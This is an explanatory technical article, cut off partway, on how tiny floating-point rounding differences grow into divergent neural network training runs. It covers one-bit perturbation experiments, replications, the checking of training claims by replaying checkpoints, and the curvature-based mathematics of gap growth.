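# How tiny numerical differences grow into different neural network training runs

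## Training steps, rounding differences and checking by replay

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable coefficients, called weights. Training looks for weights that make the function do some task well by making small corrections to them thousands or millions of times. A computer calculates each correction with limited precision, so every correction carries rounding errors, and two runs of the same program on the same data can round differently. The effect on the final weights depends on what later corrections do to the difference. This is important for anyone who wants to check how a company trained its model, because the most direct check is to rerun part of the training and see whether it produces the same weights.

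### One training step

The usual method is stochastic gradient descent. The program draws a small sample of the training data (a batch), runs the network on it and computes the loss, a single number that rises with the size of the network's mistakes. It then computes the gradient, which gives for each weight the rate at which the loss would change if that weight changed. Last, it moves every weight a short way in the direction that lowers the loss:

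$$w_t = w_{t-1} - \eta \, \nabla L_t(w_{t-1})$$

The new weights equal the old weights minus the learning rate times the gradient. Here $w_t$ is all the weights after step $t$, $\nabla L_t$ is the gradient of the average loss over that step's batch, and $\eta$ is the learning rate, a small number that the trainer picks. For example, a weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 0.02 and a learning rate of 0.1 becomes 0.498.

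Each update to the weights is a step, and a full pass through the data is an epoch. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) trained a small image classifier on 50,000 pictures for 500 epochs. With batches of 512, each epoch took about 98 steps, so the full run took roughly 49,000. The sequence of weight values over those steps is the run's training trajectory.

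Few trainers use the bare formula. With momentum, the program keeps a running total of past gradients and moves the weights by that total:

$$v_t = \mu \, v_{t-1} + \nabla L_t(w_{t-1}), \qquad w_t = w_{t-1} - \eta \, v_t$$

With $\mu = 0.9$, as in that classifier's training, a gradient's contribution to the update is still about 35% of its original size ten steps later. AdamW, an update rule common in language model training, keeps two running averages for every weight. A rounding difference in one gradient therefore affects later steps through both the weights and these stored averages.

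Training also uses randomness on purpose. The starting weights are random numbers, the program shuffles the data before each epoch and may crop or flip pictures at random, and some networks switch off random units during training (dropout). These random choices all come from a pseudo-random generator, a procedure that returns the same sequence of numbers whenever it starts from the same seed. Reusing a seed therefore reproduces the choices, at least on one kind of machine. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) point out in *OPEN-1B* that an ordinary processor, an NVIDIA graphics chip (GPU) and an Apple GPU each produce a different sequence from the same seed, because each platform has its own generator.

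What the seed does not fix is the arithmetic.

### Why the order of addition matters

A computer stores a floating-point number as a sign, a power of two, and a fixed number of binary digits called the fraction. The exact result of an operation usually falls between two storable numbers, so the computer rounds to the nearest one after every operation.

A decimal machine that keeps three significant digits can get two different sums from 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004, depending on the order in which it adds them. From left to right, 1.00 + 0.004 = 1.004, which rounds to 1.00, and adding the second 0.004 again gives 1.00. If the machine adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and 1.00 + 0.008 = 1.008, which rounds to 1.01. Floating-point addition is therefore not associative, meaning that (a + b) + c need not equal a + (b + c).

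The same thing happens in binary. NVIDIA, whose GPUs most of the experiments below use, gives an example in its white paper on floating point that adds three 32-bit numbers very close to 2, 1 and 8. The two groupings give sums near 11 that differ in the last binary digit, by about one millionth. Both results comply with the arithmetic standard that chips follow, and any compliant chip would reproduce them.

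The value of the last digit depends on the format and on the size of the number. A 32-bit number has 23 fraction bits. Of the two common 16-bit formats, FP16 has 10 and bfloat16 (BF16) has 7.

| Format | Fraction bits | Value of the last bit just above 1 | Value of the last bit for a weight near 0.0067 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit (FP32) | 23 | 0.00000012 | 0.0000000005 |
| 16-bit (FP16) | 10 | 0.00098 | 0.0000038 |
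| 16-bit (BF16) | 7 | 0.0078 | 0.000031 |

Computing in higher precision and then rounding to lower precision usually removes small numerical differences, but occasionally makes them much larger. This happens when two high-precision results lie on either side of the point where rounding switches from down to up. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) gives an example with the numbers 10.02, 13.1628… and 0.2. Adding them in two different orders in 32-bit precision gives sums that differ by about 0.000002. Rounded to FP16, the sums become 23.390625 and 23.375, a gap about eight thousand times larger. Such near-ties are bound to occur in a network with millions of weights trained for thousands of steps.

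### What changes the order

Training involves many long sums. Each entry of a matrix product is a sum of many products, each gradient is a sum over the batch, and machines that share a batch also add their gradients together. A GPU splits such a sum among thousands of parallel threads and can combine the partial results in more than one way.

In some operations, each thread adds its part to a shared total as soon as it is ready. The order of addition then depends on memory delays and other chance variations in timing, so the same program on the same chip can give a different answer on the next run. Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2024), in *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications*, tested how one such operation affects training. They trained a small network on a citation graph of 2,708 papers 1,000 times, for ten epochs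 each, with everything else fixed. All the runs reached similar losses, but no two ended with the same weights. They also found that reordering can change longer sums more. Shuffling 100 random 64-bit numbers changed their total by about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵, while shuffling a million changed it by up to 4 × 10⁻¹³.

In other operations, the order is fixed by circumstances that may differ between two runs. The software library chooses among several algorithms for the same matrix product, depending on the shapes of the matrices and the library's version. PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2026), a page in the manual of a widely used training library, describes a feature that times several algorithms at the start and keeps the fastest. Because timings fluctuate, the choice can change from run to run on the same machine. Grouping calculations can also affect the result. According to PyTorch's *Numerical accuracy*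 (2021), a matrix product computed as part of a group is not guaranteed to match, bit for bit, the same product computed alone.

Different hardware also causes rounding differences. GPU models have different numbers and sizes of computing units, so libraries divide the work differently. Chips and compilers also differ in whether they compute a × b + c as one operation, rounded once, or as two operations, each rounded separately. In an example from NVIDIA's white paper, computing x² − 1 for x = 1.0008 to five significant digits gives 0.0016006 with one rounding and 0.0016000 with two.

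GPUs can repeat a computation exactly. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) found that inference, the use of a finished language model, gave identical bits every time if the GPU model, software and batch size stayed the same, even on different physical cards. The only exceptions came from operations in which threads add to a shared total in the order they arrive. Training is somewhat harder to repeat exactly because computing gradients still relies on such operations. PyTorch lists four routines for attention, a core operation of language models, and three of them do not compute gradients repeatably by default, though settings exist that force the library to use repeatable methods.

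### Chosen randomness, numerical noise and faults

Two runs of the same training recipe can differ for more than one reason. Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Randomness in Neural Network Training*, separate the randomness that the designer adds on purpose (starting weights, shuffling, dropout) from the noise that hardware and software add. A verifier can remove the first kind by asking for the seed or the recorded draws. Numerical noise, meaning differences that come only from rounding, remains even when the seeds, data and settings are all the same. Summers and Dinneen note that the noise from cuDNN, NVIDIA's library of neural network operations, has no seed. A user can only switch it off, which reduces speed by around 15%.

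Runs can also differ because of faults, such as a defective chip returning a wrong product, a bit flipping in memory or a file getting damaged. A single rounding moves a result by at most one unit in its last place, but a fault has no such limit. For example, flipping the top bit of the exponent turns a 32-bit weight of 0.0067 into a number with 37 digits. Faults can also be small, and a small one at the start of a segment would look to a verifier much like numerical noise. The agreement between Cankaya's physical cards suggests that faults cause little of the everyday mismatch between healthy machines.

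### Replay

Suppose now that one party, the prover, has trained a model and declares how, and another party, the verifier, wants to check the declaration without repeating the whole run. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed the scheme that later work builds on. With the refinements since then it has four steps:

1. During training, the prover saves the state of the run every $k$ steps. The number $k$ is the checkpoint interval.
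2. The prover commits to the saved states by publishing a hash of them, a short fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters a single bit.
3. The verifier picks a segment, loads the state at its start and repeats the $k$ steps on the same batches.
4. The verifier compares the state that the replay reaches with the state that the prover saved at the end of the segment.

The first step requires more than the weights. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) lists what else a restart needs: the optimizer's running averages, the state of the random generator, and the positions in the learning rate schedule and the data. If any of these is missing, the replay follows a different trajectory, even if both parties are honest and their arithmetic is perfect.

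The order of steps two and three matters because a prover who knew the selection in advance could compute those segments properly and invent the rest. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) therefore has the prover commit at the end of each epoch, then selects the segments using randomness generated only afterwards, such as the next block of a blockchain.

The verifier starts each replay from the prover's saved state, not from the end of its own previous replay. *OVIG* (2026) uses a single committed state as both the end of one segment and the start of the next, so the prover can't change the state between segments. Starting from the prover's state also resets the numerical difference between the two parties' states to zero at every checkpoint, so it can grow only during the $k$ steps between checkpoints.

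### Bit-exact and approximate agreement

If the prover and verifier can make every rounding come out the same, step four is a trivial comparison of hashes, and a single wrong bit means rejection. Donaghy and colleagues distinguish determinism, which means that a machine repeats its own result, from reproducibility, which they use in the stricter sense that different kinds of hardware produce the same bits. Determinism does not imply reproducibility.

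Training can be replayed exactly, both on the same type of hardware and across different types, but this slows it down. Xia and colleagues replayed 2,100 steps of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) bit for bit on language models with 7 to 14 billion weights. For agreement across hardware, Donaghy and colleagues wrote their own operations with one fixed order of addition and trained a model of 1.6 billion weights. An outsider can repeat any step of that training on a consumer GPU or even a laptop processor, but the training ran about five times slower than with ordinary optimized software. Reproducible sums alone need not be that slow. NVIDIA offers a summation routine that returns identical bits on different GPUs and takes 20% to 30% longer on large inputs. Srivastava and colleagues instead built a trainer that computes in 64 bits, rounds to 32, and records the rounding direction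 in close cases so that the verifier can round the same way. With it they reproduced training exactly across three GPU types, for models of up to 117 million weights.

All of this requires the prover to have prepared for it. A run on ordinary fast software, replayed on whatever hardware the verifier has, will generally not match bit for bit. Hashes are then useless for the comparison, because a difference in the last bit changes them as completely as fraud would. The verifier has to measure the distance between the two end states (the reproduction error) and accept anything below a tolerance. Jia and colleagues compare this distance with a fixed threshold, while Nguyen and colleagues first divide it by the distance the weights moved during the segment. With either method, the verifier will reject honest provers if the tolerance is too small and may accept dishonest ones if it is too large.

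The right tolerance depends on how much the replay and the original differ at step $k$ if they differ in the last bit at step one.

The last bit of a 32-bit weight near 0.0067 is worth about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰. Suppose two runs differ by that amount in one weight. If each later step only added another difference of the same size, the total after a thousand steps would be at most 5 × 10⁻⁷, and a verifier could allow for it with a small tolerance. If each step instead multiplied the existing difference by a growth factor $g$ of 1.01, the difference would be some 21,000 times larger after a thousand steps. At $g = 1.02$ it would be 400 million times larger and would exceed the weight itself. Over a full training run, differences seem to grow more by multiplication than by addition, since Summers and Dinneen found that changing a single starting weight by its last bit produced networks about as varied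 as new random seeds did. But a verifier replays only a segment of the run, often a short one, so the growth rate per step matters more than the difference at the end of a full run.

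## One-bit changes compared with new random seeds

Summers and Dinneen claimed that changing the last bit of one weight matters as much as changing the random seed. Their evidence comes from fully trained networks, and later tests have confirmed the claim for some kinds of network but not for others.

### One source of randomness at a time

Repeating a run with a new seed usually changes the starting weights, the order of the data and every other random choice at once. Summers and Dinneen gave each source of randomness its own seed. To measure the effect of shuffling, for example, they trained 100 networks that had the same starting weights and differed only in the order of the data. While testing the other sources, they kept the cuDNN library in its repeatable mode. To test cuDNN, they switched that mode off and trained 100 networks with every seed fixed.

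The main test network was a 14-layer ResNet, an image classifier in which each block of layers adds a correction to its input. It sorted the small photographs of CIFAR-10, a standard test collection, into ten classes. Training lasted 500 epochs, with the learning rate rising to 0.40 over the first three and then falling gradually. The finished networks classified about 90% of the 10,000 test pictures correctly.

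Two networks can have the same accuracy and still make different mistakes, so the comparison needs more than one measure. The standard deviation (SD) of accuracy measures how much the scores vary across the 100 runs. Pairwise disagreement, also called prediction churn, is the share of test pictures that two networks label differently, averaged over all pairs. The ensemble gain is the accuracy gained by averaging the predictions of two networks, and it is zero if the networks are identical.

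| What differed between the 100 runs | SD of accuracy (points) | SD of loss | Pairwise disagreement | Ensemble gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 0.23 | 0.0074 | 10.7% | 1.82 |
| Order of the data | 0.25 | 0.0082 | 10.6% | 1.81 |
| Random crops and flips | 0.23 | 0.0072 | 10.7% | 1.83 |
| cuDNN rounding only | 0.22 | 0.0083 | 10.5% | 1.76 |
| All four | 0.26 | 0.0072 | 10.7% | 1.82 |
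| Last bit of one starting weight | 0.21 | 0.0068 | 10.6% | 1.82 |

Completely new starting weights made the networks no more varied than rounding alone did. With all four sources of variation active, the SD of accuracy was 0.26 points, hardly more than each source produced by itself. If the sources contributed independently, their variances would add and the SD would be about 0.47 points. The small differences in the accuracy column mean little, since each SD has an error of 0.01 to 0.02. The values also depend somewhat on the constants chosen for the fixed seeds, but Summers and Dinneen repeated some tests with other constants and reached the same general conclusions.

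They found the same pattern in language modelling. They trained a small recurrent network, which reads text word by word and carries a running state forward, on a collection of newspaper text called Penn Treebank. The network had three layers of 512 units. Its perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely next words the model is choosing from, averaged about 75. Changing only the starting weights gave a spread in perplexity of 0.20 and a disagreement of 17.3%. Changing only the random operations during training, such as dropout, gave 0.19 and 17.3%, and changing everything gave 0.18 and 17.4%.

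### The one-bit test

The last row of the table comes from an experiment to find the smallest change that still has the full effect. Summers and Dinneen trained the ResNet with every source of randomness fixed. They then repeated the training exactly, except that they moved one randomly chosen weight in the first layer to the next number that the 32-bit format can store. This might change −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313, a difference of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰.

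After one epoch, or about 98 steps, the two runs had accuracies of 25.74% and 25.56%, a gap of 0.18 points, or 18 of the 10,000 test pictures. The gap grew to 2.33 points after two epochs (33.45% and 31.12%) and 10.42 points after three (41.27% and 30.85%). By the end of training it had almost closed, with the original run at 90.0% and the altered run at 90.12%. Their final test losses were 0.3519 and 0.3434.

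The accuracy gap between the two runs is a poor measure of how different the networks were, both at epoch three and at the end. In the first epochs accuracy rises fast and unevenly, so if one run is slightly behind the other, they can be ten points apart for a while. At the end both runs score about 90% but make different mistakes. Repeating the test 100 times, with a different weight each time, gave the 10.6% disagreement in the table. In the language model, a one-bit change led to a spread of 0.19 in perplexity and a disagreement of 17.7%, slightly more than all random sources together produced.

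This explains why the sources in the table have such similar effects. Changing a single bit already causes nearly all of the variation, and any other change to the weights, however slight, causes at least as much. cuDNN's noise is far larger than a one-bit change. In one operation that Summers and Dinneen tested, it changed the output by 0.003%.

They also measure sensitivity as the change in the final result divided by the change in the initial weight. This ratio is about 18 million for the loss and 260 million for accuracy. It depends mostly on the size of the initial change, because new starting weights are a vastly larger change than one bit but lead to about the same final difference, so it isn't a rate of growth.

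### Why linear models are different

A linear model has a single layer, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. When Summers and Dinneen made the one-bit change in such a model, the two trajectories stayed close throughout training. The 100 finished models made the same prediction for every test picture, and their losses had a standard deviation of about 10⁻⁷.

The reason is convexity. A loss is convex if it never curves downward along any straight line through the space of weights, like a bowl. The usual classification loss has this property for a linear model. To see what it does to a small difference, take a single weight with the loss $L(w) = \tfrac{1}{2} a w^2$, whose gradient is $aw$. If two runs are a distance $\delta$ apart before a plain gradient step, they are this far apart after it:

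$$\delta_{\text{new}} = (1 - \eta a)\,\delta$$

With a learning rate $\eta$ of 0.1 and an upward curvature $a$ of 2, each step multiplies the difference between the two runs by $1 - \eta a = 0.8$. The run higher up the side of the bowl has the steeper gradient, so it moves further and closes part of the gap. With a curvature of −2, as near the top of a hill, the factor is 1.2 and the runs move apart. A convex loss has no hilltops, so differences can grow only if the learning rate is so large that steps land further from the bottom than they started, which here means $\eta a$ above 2.

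Adding a hidden layer makes the loss non-convex. Swapping two hidden units, along with all their connections, gives a different set of weights that computes the same function. If the loss were convex, the point halfway between the two sets of weights would have to be at least as good as either. But at that point the two units are identical, so the network effectively has one fewer unit.

In linear models, the effect of different starting weights is also easier to separate from the effect of different data orders and crops than it is in deeper networks. Linear models disagreed on 5.5% of the test pictures when all random sources were active, but on only 0.5% when only the starting weights varied. Their loss surface is bowl-shaped, so a difference in starting weights fades during training, while different data orders and crops keep pushing the runs apart until the end.

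Summers and Dinneen repeated the comparison on many other networks. The table gives the pairwise disagreement for some of them.

| Network and task | All random sources | One bit |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model, CIFAR-10 | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| One hidden layer (convolutional), CIFAR-10 | 12.7% | 6.4% |
| One hidden layer (fully connected), CIFAR-10 | 24.9% | 23.4% |
| Small network, MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.56% | 0.30% |
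| ResNet-14 at one eighth of its width, CIFAR-10 | 40.8% | 38.0% |
| ResNet-6, CIFAR-10 | 20.1% | 19.8% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 4.8% | 4.7% |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 6.6% | 6.5% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet (20 runs) | 20.7% | 20.6% |

In the ordinary image classifiers, changing one bit has practically as large an effect as changing the random seed. In the digit classifier and the convolutional network with one hidden layer, it has about half the effect. Depth alone can't explain the difference, since a one-bit change has nearly the full effect in a fully connected network with one hidden layer. Summers and Dinneen suggest that the network's architecture, its capacity and how much it overfits its data may together determine the size of the effect.

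### What "as large as a different seed" means

After training, networks whose starting weights differed in one bit vary about as much as networks that started from entirely different random choices. The spread of scores is about the same in both groups, and so is the rate at which pairs of networks disagree.

The disagreement between networks and the spread in their accuracy aren't independent pieces of evidence. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, trained hundreds of thousands of CIFAR-10 classifiers and found that, after long enough training, they make their mistakes almost independently from one test picture to the next. If that also holds for the 14-layer ResNet, the disagreement largely determines the spread. When two networks differ in whether they are right on at most 10.6% of 10,000 pictures, independent mistakes give an SD of accuracy of at most 0.23 points,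 about what the table shows. The spread therefore doesn't mean that some runs produce better networks. Jordan estimates that the variance would be about 20 times smaller if one could test on all pictures of the same kind instead of a sample of 10,000.

The two kinds of run can lead to the same result without being equally far apart in weights at every step. At the start, one pair differs by 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ in a single weight, while the other differs in all of them. The differences could then grow at very different rates and still lead to the same result. For a distance to rise from 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 1, it must grow two-billion-fold. If that growth is spread evenly over all 49,000 steps of the ResNet's training, it requires a factor of only 1.0004 per step. If it happens within the first three epochs, it requires about 1.076 per step. A verifier who replays 100 steps would see an initial difference grow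 by about 4% in the slow case and roughly 1,500-fold in the fast one. The accuracy gaps in the first epochs suggest that growth was fast in this network, at least at the beginning, but they don't give a value for $g$.

Even at the end of training, two pairs of networks can disagree equally without being equally far apart in weights. Summers and Dinneen compared the networks' predictions and internal activations, not their weights. In one case where weights were compared, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) repeated the pre-training of a language model with a billion weights, using the same seed on different hardware. They report in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* that the new model's weights ended 94.4% as far from the original's as those of a run with a different seed.

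### Noise that starts late

These results may arise because training is sensitive to small differences only at the very beginning, before the network has learned anything. Summers and Dinneen tested this by training 100 copies of the ResNet identically for some number of epochs, then letting one source of randomness differ between them until the end of training. If the explanation were right, introducing the differences later should have made the finished networks much more alike.

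When the randomness began after 50 of the 500 epochs, or about 4,900 steps, the spread in accuracy was nearly as large as when the randomness was present from the start. Starting it even later reduced the spread only gradually.

This test differs from making a single small change late in training. Once the runs begin to shuffle their data differently, for example, every later step adds a new, large difference, so the runs can drift apart even if training amplifies differences very little. Jordan also tested a single small change by multiplying one weight by 1.001 at some point during training and changing nothing else. The later the change came, the less the finished networks disagreed. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, also find that the effect of a tiny perturbation diminishes rapidly over training.

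Replaying training on other hardware adds noise at every step, as in the late-start test, but each addition is as small as a rounding error, like the one-bit change. The late-start result alone therefore does not show that a segment replayed from the middle of training will diverge quickly.

### Replications on image classifiers

There were signs before the 2021 paper that rounding matters as much as seeds. In *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets*, Morin and Willetts (2020) fixed the starting weights and batch order and found that GPU noise caused more variation than either.

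The closest replication of the last-bit result is by Sun, Lao and colleagues (2022), in *Surprising Instabilities in Training Deep Networks and a Theoretical Analysis*. They multiplied each update's gradient by an odd number such as 3 and divided the learning rate by the same number. Mathematically, the update stays the same, but floating-point rounding can change its last bit. Multiplying by a power of two would not work, because it changes only the exponent. They trained a 56-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 with six such multipliers, including 1, and with six different batch orders. The SD in accuracy averaged 0.16 points when only the rounding changed and 0.17 when only the batches changed. Each SD rests on just six runs, and individual values ranged from 0.09 to 0.27, so the close match is partly luck. Still, the spreads were of similar size even though the rounding disturbed each gradient only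 about a hundred-millionth as much as the choice of batch did. Unlike the one-bit test, this one adds new noise at every step, so it is closer to what happens in a replay.

Jordan tried to replicate the one-bit result and found that it depends on how long training lasts. After 128 epochs, networks that differed only in one altered starting weight disagreed on 5.14% of the test pictures, compared with 5.19% for networks with different seeds. In short training runs, the figures were 7.0% to 7.5% for the altered weight and about 8.5% for new seeds. The altered weight had less effect than new seeds in these short runs even though it was changed by a tenth of a percent, which is thousands of times larger than a change to its last bit. Doing the first step in 16-bit instead of 32-bit precision had a similar effect to altering the weight.

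Training length also affects how much each separate seed matters. In Jordan's 64-epoch runs, the standard deviation in accuracy was 0.158 points when only the starting weights changed and 0.160 when all three sources of randomness changed. In single-epoch runs, changing any one source gave 25% to 40% less variation than changing all three. Summers and Dinneen saw little dependence on training length, but their shortest one-bit runs on CIFAR-10 lasted 200 epochs.

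### Other kinds of network

Outside image classification, the results are more mixed. *Uncertain but Useful* (Gonzalez-Pepe, Sivakolunthu and colleagues, 2025) examines FastSurfer, a network that divides brain scans into anatomical regions. It compares training with random rounding errors, about the size of the last bit, in the floating-point operations against training with 15 different seeds. The brain regions where rounding made the results vary most were mostly the regions where seeds did so too, with a rank correlation of 0.877. Rounding caused slightly more variation overall. The networks were compared after only ten epochs, and the seeded runs used a GPU while the rounding runs used a CPU, but the results support the claim for a practical task.

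*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) provides evidence on whether one source of randomness causes about as much variation in language models as several. In a model with 300 million weights, the final loss had a standard deviation of 0.0076 when only the starting weights varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied, and 0.0082 when both varied. Each figure comes from five runs, which is too few to tell whether the three differ. The experiment included no runs that differed only in rounding, so it doesn't show how much variation rounding alone would cause.

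Yeung (2026), in *How Small Can We Go?*, comes nearest to a one-bit test on something other than a classifier. The networks are sparse autoencoders, which have one hidden layer and learn to describe a language model's internal activations as combinations of a few "features". Yeung changed the training data, a store of 15 billion numbers, rather than a starting weight. Training twice on identical data gave identical networks. When about 15,000 of the numbers differed in their last bit, the retrained network recovered 70.5% of the original features, whereas a new seed recovered only 23.0%. This is a partial failure to replicate, because the tiny change had a large effect but one well short of a new seed's. Many of the missing features had only shifted, and the network trained on the altered data recovered 89.8% under a looser standard for a match.

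The effect also hardly depended on the size of the change. Changing 77 of the 15 billion numbers produced the full drop, and rounding all of them to 16 bits, a much larger change, lowered the share only to 60.6%. Changing a single number left 99.98% of the features intact, but that number probably influenced training only near the end, when the difference had little time to grow.

*What Does Graph Self-Supervision Add to Node Classification?* (2026) reports a similar partial result for small graph networks. It compares networks trained with the same seeds on a GPU and on a laptop processor, using different versions of PyTorch. For one common type of graph network, the accuracy gap between a run and its repeat averaged between 0.59 and 0.89 points, roughly half the gap expected between runs with unrelated seeds. The two PyTorch versions may have produced different starting weights, in which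 case rounding would account for even less of the difference.

The clearest counterexample comes from an image generator. In *The FID Lottery*, Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026) trained the same model 24 times for 400,000 steps with all seeds fixed, so only rounding differed between runs. They scored each model by FID, a standard measure of how closely the statistics of 50,000 generated images match those of real ones. The standard deviation of the score was 0.047 across these runs, compared with 0.438 for models with different seeds. Even generating a new set of images from the same model changed the score more than rounding did.

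The weights of the identically seeded generators typically ended 5% to 6% of their total length apart, though one run was 33% away. Dufour and colleagues describe the models as "genuinely different networks". That is fair, but most of these runs stayed fairly close together, since two unrelated weight vectors of equal length would be about 140% apart. In the 14-layer ResNet, a single source of randomness was enough to produce the full variation, but here each source produced only part of it. Varying only the starting weights, only the data order or only the noise that this kind of training deliberately adds gave SDs of 0.294, 0.221 and 0.336, compared with 0.438 when all three varied. If these sources were independent, their SDs would combine to 0.50, not far above the measured value.

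So long training is not enough to make rounding differences have the same effect as a new seed. The learning rate may be part of the explanation. Sun and colleagues found that rounding differences in their ResNet shrank when the learning rate was small enough. Summers and Dinneen found that varying the peak learning rate from 0.10 to 0.40 did not make the finished networks more alike, but those rates are all fairly large. Nobody has rerun the image generator at several learning rates to see whether copies with the same seed would separate further.

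## The mathematics of growth from step to step

Whether a rounding difference grows, fades or stays the same size depends on the curvature of the loss around the weights that the two runs pass through. While the difference is small, one equation describes how each step changes it. The equation also separates training's amplification of old differences from the hardware's addition of new ones, two processes that look alike in finished networks.

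### The gap after one step

Let $w_t$ and $w'_t$ be the weights of two runs after step $t$. The gap $d_t = w'_t - w_t$ is the list of differences between them, one for each weight. Both runs take a plain gradient step on the same batch with the same learning rate, but they make different rounding errors, $r_t$ and $r'_t$:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \nabla L(w_t) + r_t, \qquad w'_{t+1} = w'_t - \eta \nabla L(w'_t) + r'_t$$

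Subtracting the first equation from the second gives the new gap:

$$d_{t+1} = d_t - \eta\,[\nabla L(w_t + d_t) - \nabla L(w_t)] + z_t, \qquad z_t = r'_t - r_t$$

The bracket is the amount by which the gradient changes from one run's weights to the other's. If the gap is small, this change is very nearly proportional to it and equals $H_t d_t$. Here $H_t$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, whose entries give the rate at which the gradient for one weight changes as another weight moves. With $I$ for the identity matrix, which leaves a gap as it is, the equation becomes

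$$d_{t+1} = (I - \eta H_t)\, d_t + z_t$$

Kwok and colleagues derive the same equation without the noise term. The approximation omits terms that depend on the square of the gap, which is 10⁻¹⁶ for a gap of 10⁻⁸. It holds at any stage of training, not only near a minimum, but $H_t$ changes at every step because the weights and the batch change.

The noise $z_t$ is the difference between the two runs' rounding errors, so it is zero if both runs round identically, even if those errors are large. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) isolates this term in language models trained with reinforcement learning by changing only the order of addition and the shapes of the matrix operations, which leaves the exact gradient the same. Repeating one configuration reproduced the result bit for bit in five out of five runs, whereas switching configurations could lead to large differences in behaviour.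 The equation fits reinforcement learning less well because the model generates its own training data. Once a rounding difference changes a single generated word, the two runs train on different batches, and $z_t$ is no longer tiny.

### Curvature and the growth factor

The Hessian is symmetric, so the space of weights has a set of perpendicular directions, and along each one the Hessian acts as multiplication by a number $h$, the curvature in that direction. Leaving out new noise, one step multiplies the part of the gap along each direction by $1 - \eta h$. This extends the single-weight example of the bowl and the hilltop to a whole network. With a learning rate of 0.1, the effect is as follows.

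| Curvature $h$ | $1 - \eta h$ | Effect on the gap in one step |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1.2 | Grows by 20% |
| 0 | 1 | Stays the same |
| 5 | 0.5 | Halves |
| 10 | 0 | Disappears |
| 15 | −0.5 | Halves and changes sign |
| 20 | −1 | Changes sign only |
| 22 | −1.2 | Grows by 20% and changes sign |

A gap therefore grows where the curvature is negative or above $2/\eta$, and shrinks in between. Where the curvature is above $2/\eta$, both runs overshoot the bottom of the valley, and the one that started farther from the bottom overshoots by more. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the loss has curvature 20 in one direction and 1 in the other. At a learning rate of 0.09, each step multiplies the gap by −0.8 in the steep direction and 0.91 in the other, so any gap shrinks. At 0.11 the factors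 are −1.2 and 0.89, and after 50 steps the gap in the steep direction is about 9,000 times its original size.

Real networks come close to this limit. Cohen and colleagues trained networks using all the training data at every step and tracked the sharpness, which is the largest curvature in any direction. It tended to rise until it reached $2/\eta$ and then hovered there or slightly above. When the steps were small enough that sharpness always stayed below the limit, it rose from 6.3 to 2,228 for a VGG image classifier, compared with a limit of 20 at a learning rate of 0.1.

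Above the limit, the equation predicts endless growth in the steepest direction. In a small network trained at a learning rate of 0.01, the weights initially did swing back and forth in that direction with increasing amplitude, for about 215 steps, until the loss jumped. Training then recovered, and the loss kept falling, though unevenly. High curvature can therefore amplify a gap in bursts without doing so throughout training. With small random batches, the sharpness doesn't settle at a fixed value, but the learning rate and batch size still strongly influence it.

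Many directions have almost no curvature. *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks* (Chemnitz, Engel and colleagues, 2026) explains why. Fitting $N$ training examples with $q$ outputs each means satisfying $qN$ equations. If the network has more weights than that, the perfect solutions typically form a continuous surface, along which the loss is flat. A network with 11 million weights that fits ten outputs for each of 50,000 images would have at least 10.5 million flat directions at such a solution. Training multiplies a gap along these directions by exactly 1, so the gap neither grows nor shrinks. Weight decay, a common addition that pulls every weight towards zero, adds a little curvature in every direction. But with a learning rate of 0.1 and a decay of 0.0005, a gap in a flat direction keeps 95% of its size after 1,000 steps.

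The growth factor $g$ of the whole gap is its length after a step divided by its length before. Without new noise, $g$ lies between the smallest and largest values of $|1 - \eta h|$, depending on the gap's direction. If the Hessian stayed the same, the direction with the largest factor would eventually dominate, whatever the original difference was, but this can take many steps. In a network with a million weights, a change to one weight typically has only about a thousandth of its length along any particular direction. If that direction grows by 1% per step, its part of the gap takes about 700 steps to reach the size of the original change. The total gap may even shrink in the meantime, so a short replay can miss growth that a longer one would show.

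### Lyapunov exponents

Growth factors multiply, so their logarithms add. The finite-time Lyapunov exponent is the average logarithm of the growth factor over $k$ steps:

$$\Lambda_k = \frac{1}{k} \ln \frac{\lVert d_k \rVert}{\lVert d_0 \rVert}$$

Here $\lVert d \rVert$ is the length of the gap. An exponent of 0.01 per step means that the gap grows by an average factor of $e^{0.01}$, or about 1.01, per step. The limiting Lyapunov exponent is the limit of $\Lambda_k$ as $k$ goes to infinity, for an infinitesimal initial gap. If it is positive, nearby runs separate exponentially and stay sensitive to small changes indefinitely. *Stochasticity of Deterministic Gradient Descent* (Kong and Tao, 2020) shows that gradient descent can behave this way without random batches when the learning rate is large and the loss has many fine ripples.

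The two exponents can have opposite signs. Jiménez-González, Soriano and Lacasa (2025), in *Leveraging chaotic transients in the training of artificial neural networks*, use a loss with a single weight and two valleys:

$$L(w) = \tfrac{1}{4} w^4 - \tfrac{1}{2} w^2$$

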